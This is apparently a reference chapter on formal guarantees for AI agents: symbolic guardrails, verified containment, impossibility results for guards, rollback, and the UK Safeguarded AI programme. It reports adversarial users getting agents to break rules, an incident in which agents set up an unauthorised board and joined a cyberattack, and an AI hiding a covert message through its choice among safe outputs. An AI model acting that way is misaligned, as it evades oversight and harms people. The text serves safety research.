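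A review of 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents found that 49 gave the agent no explicit rules. Another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only five stated rules for the whole agent that someone could check against its actions, and all five were for agents with a fixed job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated such rules, which is a bad sign for guarantees about these agents, because rules have to be written before anyone can enforce them.

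Hong and colleagues then checked whether code could enforce each rule in three benchmarks, which covered an airline's customer-service assistant, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for electronic medical records. The medical benchmark had no safety rules, so they had language models write some. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), including 59 of the 69 rules (86%) in the two benchmarks that came with their own and 34 of the 57 medical rules (60%).

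Most of the checks are simple. For example, before an agent can cancel a ticket, the code checks whether the customer owns it and whether any part of the trip has been flown. The original airline benchmark included the second rule only in the model's instructions, so an agent could cancel a flight that had already happened. Only five of the 93 rules needed more complicated code, which tracks the order of calls or where information has gone.

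Finally, they ran the agents with and without the guardrails:

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

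On 50 medical tasks in which the user tried to get the agent to break a rule, the agent broke one in 62% of runs without guardrails. With guardrails, it broke no enforceable rule in any run. This result follows from the design, because the same code detects and blocks violations. The result covers only the rules that the team put into code.

Agents completed more tasks with guardrails in all four comparisons, although people often expect guardrails to make agents less useful. The airline improvements could be due to chance because there were only 50 tasks, but the in-car and medical improvements are statistically significant. The medical result depends on the agent's tools, however. When the agent wrote its own web requests instead of using eight prepared tools, it completed 64% of tasks without guardrails and 67% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

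Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking a call helps because the agent gets an error message naming the rule it broke, and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar effect from small Python checks, which blocked the action that would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to complete. Current models would probably break fewer rules than GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old, but a lower rate does not guarantee that an agent will never break one.

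The 33 rules that code could not enforce were mostly of four kinds:

- rules about tone, such as staying neutral with patients;
- rules against making things up;
- rules about the order of steps in a conversation;
- rules that need common sense, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

Developers can sometimes replace a rule like the last one with a cruder rule that code can check. Hong and colleagues give the example of blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule also blocks compensation for a customer who writes "I'd like some money back".

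### A proof that covers every possible model

Guardrail code can have bugs, and the software around it might run a call without checking it first. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses this by verifying the framework, the software that carries out the model's chosen actions.

The proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions. It represents the model as a Dafny procedure that returns an action and is declared without a body. Dafny has to assume that this procedure could return any action of the declared type, so it accepts only proofs that hold for all of them.

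The method was applied to PocketFlow, a minimal open-source framework with four kinds of action. The policy had three parts: the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. The proof is by induction, like the one for the car. Suppose that every read so far was inside the workspace, and the model now returns any action. If the action is a read outside the workspace, the framework does nothing and the history does not change. If it is a read inside, the history gains one permitted entry. Either way, every read in the history is still inside the workspace. The proofs for the other two parts work the same way.

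This argument is about a short abstract description of the framework, so a second proof connects it to the detailed version. The second proof shows that whenever the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can take a matching step in response to the same action. Every sequence of steps in the detailed version therefore matches a safe sequence in the abstract version. Dafny checks both proofs and translates the verified program into Python.

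The proof represents the model only as a list of possible actions, so a developer can swap in a larger or adversarial model without proving anything again. The proof grows only with the number of kinds of action. PocketFlow has four, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tested the method on frameworks with dozens.

The guarantee depends on which actions the interface allows. If the approved list includes a tool that runs any command, the proof shows only that the agent called an approved tool, and that tool can do anything the computer allows. The theorem also assumes that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. A direct network connection, or a bug in Python or the operating system, would break that assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox.

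Claude wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. One experiment shows why people still need to read the specification. An agent that retrieves documents was supposed to open only those on an approved list, but the specification template had an entry only for tool calls, not for documents. When Claude did not have access to the agent's code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule applied to them. When it had access to the code, it identified the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list then held because there were no recorded calls to check, and Dafny accepted the proof. The specification also passed three automatic tests designed to catch empty or overly weak specifications.

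### Rice's theorem and the limits of guards

Many AI agents write and run their own programs. No guard can read arbitrary programs and block all the harmful ones without also blocking some harmless ones.

The proof uses the halting problem. For any program P, one can build a second program that runs P in isolation and then performs a forbidden action. The second program is harmful exactly when P eventually finishes. A guard that classified every program correctly could therefore determine whether any given P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem shows more generally that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

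*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is true. It is a few lines long and easy to read, but a guard would have to prove the conjecture to clear it.

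Three papers from November 2026 work out what this means for AI. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count a program as dangerous if it behaves the same as some known dangerous program. They prove that no guard can block every such program without also blocking others, and that any method that certifies only safe agents must fail to certify some safe agent.

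Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider guards that check a language model's text. They assume the model could produce any text. A perfect guard then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If no algorithm can, every guard that blocks all the forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

Pérez-Acle adds that, as with testing, running a program for long enough will reveal any forbidden action it takes, but no amount of observation can prove that it will never take one.

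Real computers have limited memory and time, which makes these questions decidable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that this does not help much. If an agent's context, the information it works from, holds 100 entries with 256 possible values each, a verifier that only observes the agent's behavior may have to check about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ contexts. Reading the agent's code does not remove the problem, because the question is PSPACE-complete and so at least as hard as verifying neural networks, which is NP-complete. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for time limits. Any checker that always correctly predicts what a program will do within a given time must take about that long on some programs.

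### What the theorems leave open

The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper is stronger than its theorems, and they write that safe agents may still be possible. Their theorems and Rice's theorem apply to a single method that must work for every program. These results do not prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, especially one written with a proof in mind. PocketFlow and seL4 are examples.

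A guard can also be imperfect but sound, meaning that it blocks everything forbidden, even if it blocks some harmless things too. According to Pérez-Acle, a useful sound guard needs a checkable list that includes every program the guard must allow and none that it must block. Any other program may be on the list or not. Linux's eBPF verifier works this way, admitting only the programs it can show to be safe. So does proof-carrying code, where each program must come with a proof of its own safety and the guard only has to check the proof. A guard of this kind would block the Goldbach program, but few users would need to run it.

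Refusals can do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked output could be the warning or remedy that someone needed. Their theorem does not show how often this happens, since a guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts that nobody ever writes.

Pérez-Acle tested how often the problem comes up by generating 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Running the programs for eight steps missed up to 30% of the harmful ones, depending on program length, while running them for 128 steps missed none. Random programs don't represent what an AI writes well, and a program written to mislead a guard could wait longer than 128 steps before acting. But the result suggests that the hard cases are rare unless someone deliberately creates them.

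Checking actions while the program runs is the most useful way around this problem. A guard cannot determine whether the program built from P will ever reach its forbidden action, but a gate can block the action if the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break the rules. The monitor must also be able to observe and stop every action. The symbolic guardrails and the PocketFlow policy easily meet the first condition because they compare file paths, names and numbers. Whether the second condition holds depends on the rest of the system.

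### Harms that no rule on a single action captures

An agent can cause harm by giving bad advice, even though sending a message looks harmless. A medical assistant that recommends the wrong dose breaks no rule about files or payments. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method because a proof about which actions an agent takes does not cover what its words mean. If the agent must enter the dose in a separate field, a checker can compare it with a table of limits. For advice in ordinary prose, developers must rely on fallible judges.

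Some harms come from a series of steps that are each permitted. If people know the harmful pattern in advance, a rule that checks the agent's past actions can block it, as the daily limit does for many small payments. But nobody can list every harmful combination, and the gate blocks only the listed ones.

Secrecy is especially hard to state as a rule about actions. A report reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and a single run cannot show that. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure that relies on finite evidence can confirm every leak, or confirm that every secure program is secure. A cautious rule can still be sound. For example, an agent barred from sending anything to outsiders after reading a confidential file cannot leak the file through its messages, but it also cannot send harmless ones.

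A check can also go out of date between steps. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) describe an agent that helps someone renew a passport. The agent checks the application and records that it is ready, but then the user edits a required field. The record in the agent's context now describes an old draft. They show that a sound guard may accept an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that fits what the guard has observed. The guard therefore has to repeat the check or be able to tell that the application has not been edited since the last one.

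Franco and Gershenson prove that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In their example, one agent only sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program only if it receives that number. Testing either agent separately finds nothing wrong. They also cite an incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on a board that one of them had set up without permission. About 90% of the agents active on the board took part in a cyberattack. Monitoring all the agents at once is the same problem as monitoring one large agent, but it is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different companies.

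### Whether agents have a safe fallback

A gate that enforces prohibitions can always block an action without breaking any of them, but blocking can still harm the people involved. An agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's booking may have cancelled the old flight without buying the new one. The car could brake and the F-16 could pull up, and engineers had proved or tested that those manoeuvres work. An interrupted AI agent has no comparable general manoeuvre for returning its surroundings to a safe state.

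The nearest equivalent is to undo what the agent has done. *POLAR* (2026) gives the classical definition, under which an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the previous state. Changes to the agent's own files usually meet this definition, because the computer can save a copy and restore it. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment to the same earlier point, but lets the agent keep what it learned from the failed attempt.

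*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing messages from an agent's context does not undo a file change or a request already sent to another computer. It may not fully reset the model either. In 25 of 63 audited cases, data that the server had kept from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision, although the text of that attempt was gone.

Emails and payments are harder to undo because their effects are outside the system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the agents it covered, and that undoing outside effects was rarer still. Some systems use compensating actions, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. SagaLLM, which *POLAR* describes, prepares one for each step of a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. A language model writes these compensating actions, so they lack the proof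 that a baseline controller in a Simplex system would have. They also may not undo every effect, since a customer who gets a refund has still spent days without the money.

Developers can also delay effects that they cannot undo. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that holding external actions in a buffer and checking them before release reduced irreversible mistakes. Buffering also makes some duties enforceable. A gate that can only allow or block actions cannot ensure that every payment gets a confirmation, but Ray notes that a mechanism can do so by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives.

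Saved copies and a buffer give an agent something like a recoverable region, the set of states in which everything it has done is either reversible or still waiting for release. The agent can work freely inside that region, and the strictest checks apply when an action would leave it. Someone first has to determine which actions are reversible, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) examines a scheme for classifying agents' actions by reversibility. The delay can also do harm, for example if the buffer holds up an urgent prescription.

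## The Safeguarded AI programme and guarantees for general AI

The gates in the last section check what an agent does without predicting the effects of its actions. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme, set out to supply those predictions, so that even a very capable AI could have the kind of guarantee the braking car has. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, launched the programme in 2024 with £59 million and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. It is the largest attempt to apply the methods in this reference to general AI, and it has changed direction twice.

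### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, led the group that developed its framework, Guaranteed Safe AI. The group defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and should cover every effect that matters for safety. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about risk. A verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the model. That evidence may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the true value with more computing time.

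The braking guarantee has the same components, but its designer could write all of them by hand. For a more general AI, people would need help from machines or would have to settle for something weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | In between | Top of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
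| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 2: plain English that an AI interprets; 3: hand-written formulas for limited properties | 7: everything people might want in every situation |
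| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

On these scales, the braking car has a level 3 specification and a level 10 proof, and its equations would rate about 3 as a world model. A chatbot that has plain-English instructions and has passed a standard set of tests rates 2 for its specification, 2 for verification and 0 for its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues count only verifiers at level 8 or above as giving strong guarantees.

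People are among the hardest things to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible actions for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them, much as the 2022 ACAS X theorem covers an intruder aircraft that flies adversarially within its limits.

Any doubt about the world model carries over into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe within the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system makes one decision a second, this lower bound falls to about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Renewal helps only if somebody also compares the model with what happened in the meantime.

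### The gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed that frontier AI should help build a "gatekeeper", which lets an autonomous system operate only within limits that people have agreed on. Suppose the task is to balance an electricity grid, one of the applications Dalrymple considered. The work would go in this order:

1. Engineers and language models write a mathematical model of the grid, using scientific papers and measurements. People review every change, as programmers review code.
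2. The people affected agree on a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. A training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller that is easier to verify. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller fails, that situation becomes training data.
4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every plausible starting condition.
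5. A small, formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and only a controller with an accepted proof goes live.

The impossibility results in the last section do not rule this plan out, because the training aims for a controller that is easy to verify. Nobody has to trust the AI that becomes the controller, so it could be far more capable than people. But a proof checker cannot catch an error in the model, so Dalrymple planned to limit the AIs that help write the model to roughly human level.

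One of Dalrymple's sample specifications allows at most a one in 10,000 probability that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing. The specification therefore excludes harm that would have happened anyway. An AI that does nothing always passes, so the plan calls for a separate specification of success at the task. Someone must still define "harmed" for each application.

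Dalrymple suggested using the Black-Box Simplex design when a complete proof about a neural controller is infeasible. In this design, a backup controller takes over whenever a check cannot show in time that the next action is recoverable. A separate monitor compares sensor readings with the model and warns people when the two diverge.

Dalrymple wanted early applications with well-understood science, good measurements and no chaotic behaviour, where the difficulty came mostly from the number of interacting parts. These criteria fit electricity grids and supply chains but exclude most of what people ask chatbots to do.

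Dalrymple's larger, political hope was that a successful demonstration would persuade rival developers and governments to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In Dalrymple's simple game-theory model, their agreement depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much of AI's economic value they could still get. The plan aimed for a restriction of less than 15 years that still gave them more than 5% of that value.

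### The change of course

In November 2025 the agency cancelled the machine-learning strand, which was to have given £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and moved the money to proof tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple therefore expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought the selection would more likely than not have ended with no winner.

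ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim assumed developers might hold back AI with dangerous uses, but they released it.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then replaced Dalrymple as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she judged that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where HACMS had shown that verified software can withstand expert attackers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate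 over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

The tools include a common language for modelling very different systems, which Ammann hopes will do for uncertain knowledge what SQL did for databases. Many AI agents would work in parallel on a shared store of models and proofs, and a statement could be added to the store as a theorem only with a valid proof. Other tools would help people find hidden assumptions in specifications, the main thing they would still have to take on trust.

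General-purpose models have become good at writing proofs without special training from the programme. The cancelled strand is therefore evidence that one part of the original plan was right, but not that gatekeepers work. The world model is easiest to write for software, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does. By starting with software, the programme has postponed the hardest part of the original plan.

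### What the projects have delivered

The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. In April 2025 nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, received awards to develop applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

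The best-documented application is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses, which it is now working with companies to build and test. This work covers much of the first step of the gatekeeper plan, but the team has not yet announced a controller with a proof.

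By October 2026 ARIA had also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offers three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, according to ARIA. The teams will build software with machine-checked security proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. Neither the projects nor the call has produced results yet. The red-team attacks should make the results more informative than proofs alone, because an attack can succeed by breaking an assumption that the proof relies on.

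### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson has argued that the framework cannot protect against the AI threats that matter most. The published replies come from the framework's supporters, including people who work on the programme.

Dickson's main point is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has adequate symbolic models of biology or society. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022 the most advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Misinformation is harder still, because a chatbot's developer cannot know who will read an answer or what they will do with it.

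The reply is that a model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only a temperature below 50 degrees is less informative than one that predicts 31.4, but a proof can rely on it if the temperature does stay below 50. The braking car example uses this idea by assuming that the brakes can slow the car by at least 4 m/s², instead of predicting the exact grip of the road.

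Supporters propose checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This requires comparing each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, which is far less work than simulating a body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies. It seems a fair answer for viruses if scientists can predict protein binding reliably enough, but it would miss toxins and crop diseases.

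One of the framework's authors has also replied that the proposal for DNA synthesis machines was narrower than Dickson assumed. Experts would approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. Engineers could plausibly verify that restriction. However, the 2024 paper also describes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

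Dickson adds that even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping a fragment of brain tissue about a millionth the size of a whole brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Supporters answer that a proof covering a range of starting conditions does not need exact measurements. This works when physics or engineering limits the range, as it does for brakes or for demand on a grid. People's possible reactions to a message have no such limit. A model that allows for every possible reaction is sound, but no useful message could pass a check against it. Supporters accept that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

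Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. They argue that adequate world models must then be possible too. The argument shows that something can make the predictions, but the world model may exist only inside a neural network that nobody can inspect, which is level 1 on their scale.

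AI progress has done little to weaken these objections. Language models can write equations faster than people, but checking whether equations about biology or society are true still takes measurements and experiments.

### Specifications, examples and timing

Dickson also argues that nobody can specify harm. A genuine photograph, for instance, can be misinformation when shown in a misleading context. Supporters reply that a gatekeeper needs only a description of the states that one system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, rather than a general definition of harm. With a Simplex design, the specification can be simpler still, because the verifier checks only that the backup can recover. AI can also help people correct a draft specification by producing examples in which it gives a surprising answer.

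That answers the objection for narrow systems. For a general assistant, supporters propose a separate gatekeeper for each kind of task, but tasks without a clear boundary would have none. Work on verified code shows that better models can find gaps in a specification, but they cannot settle people's disagreements about what it should require.

Few physical systems in use have the kind of guarantees the framework promises, although such guarantees would be valuable even without AI. Dickson cites the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal methods to rule out certain software failures before it landed on Mars in 2021. By one analysis, programming errors account for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so the verification did not address the other 80%. Supporters point to formal methods in aviation and railways. The ACAS X theorems give some support to each side, since they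 are proofs about moving aircraft but hold only within models that limit how the intruder can fly.

Dickson's prediction about timing has held up worst. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought that only superintelligence would help greatly with the whole approach, and that this would come too late. In 2026, the proofs for 123 libraries took a few weeks, and the cancelled strand shows that even the programme underestimated the pace. The objection is out of date, at least for proof search, but it still applies to modelling, which Dickson considered the harder part.

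Another objection is that a proof may not describe the system someone is using. A DNA synthesiser could come with a valid proof about a design that differs from the one the factory built, and a person using an AI service over the internet cannot inspect the system at all. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a system, and hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann still listed matching proofs to systems as an open problem in 2026. Stronger AI does not solve this problem, and may make it worse by helping attackers find ways to fake the evidence.

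A hostile AI could also misuse its freedom to choose among safe answers. If 1,024 schedules for a grid all meet the specification, the AI can send a hidden 10-bit message to someone who sees the schedule by picking a particular one. At one schedule every five minutes, that comes to 360 bytes a day, enough for a short paragraph. Supporters propose requiring a second proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification, which leaves the AI only the choice between answering and refusing. But a specification with exactly one solution is much harder to write, and supporters allow a looser version that caps how much information the choice can carry.

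### Layers of guards

Another way safety engineers handle a component that nobody fully understands is to depend on it as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply this to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Testing alone cannot show that a critical system fails rarely enough, so engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative".

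They recommend layers of guards instead. In a driverless car, a second perception system of a different design could check the first. Simpler guards would monitor both, and the last layer would be conventional emergency braking, which engineers can verify fully. The car could also recognise narrow sets of conditions, such as an empty motorway in daylight, and use a guard designed for each. Only the last layer needs strong evidence, and the other layers reduce how often the car relies on it.

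Gatekeepers are less speculative than they may seem, because they resemble runtime assurance. Neither approach requires anyone to understand the network, and both include a monitor and a backup. The guarantee holds only within the world model, and the monitor can detect when that model no longer fits, as ModelPlex does. This is why a system with a guarantee still has a use for a monitor, though some critics find the combination odd.

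The main disagreement is about how far a proof can rely on a world model. A gatekeeper's proof depends on one model and cannot reveal what that model leaves out. A capable AI makes this worse, because a search for the best controller that passes the check will tend to find the model's errors. For example, if the grid model ignores how transformers heat up, the search may select a controller that overheats them, since the model does not penalise this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for specifications, which must be highly accurate if a strong optimiser is used to satisfy them. Layers of different designs help because a controller that exploits one layer's mistake still has to get past the others.

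Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every task. A guard needs a model of the world in terms that people understand, and a very capable AI may represent the world in quite different terms. They put more weight on aligning the AI's goals and making society more resilient. Ammann also turned to resilience in the revised plan, though mainly because agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

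In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby thought that general AI was not yet in sight and that language models were already approaching the limits of scaling. Five months later, Dalrymple reported that models had kept exceeding expectations. Faster progress weakens Bloomfield and Rushby's case for treating general AI as a distant problem. But it strengthens their argument about guards, because it leaves less time to find out whether a human-readable world model can constrain an AI that understands the world better than the people who wrote the model.
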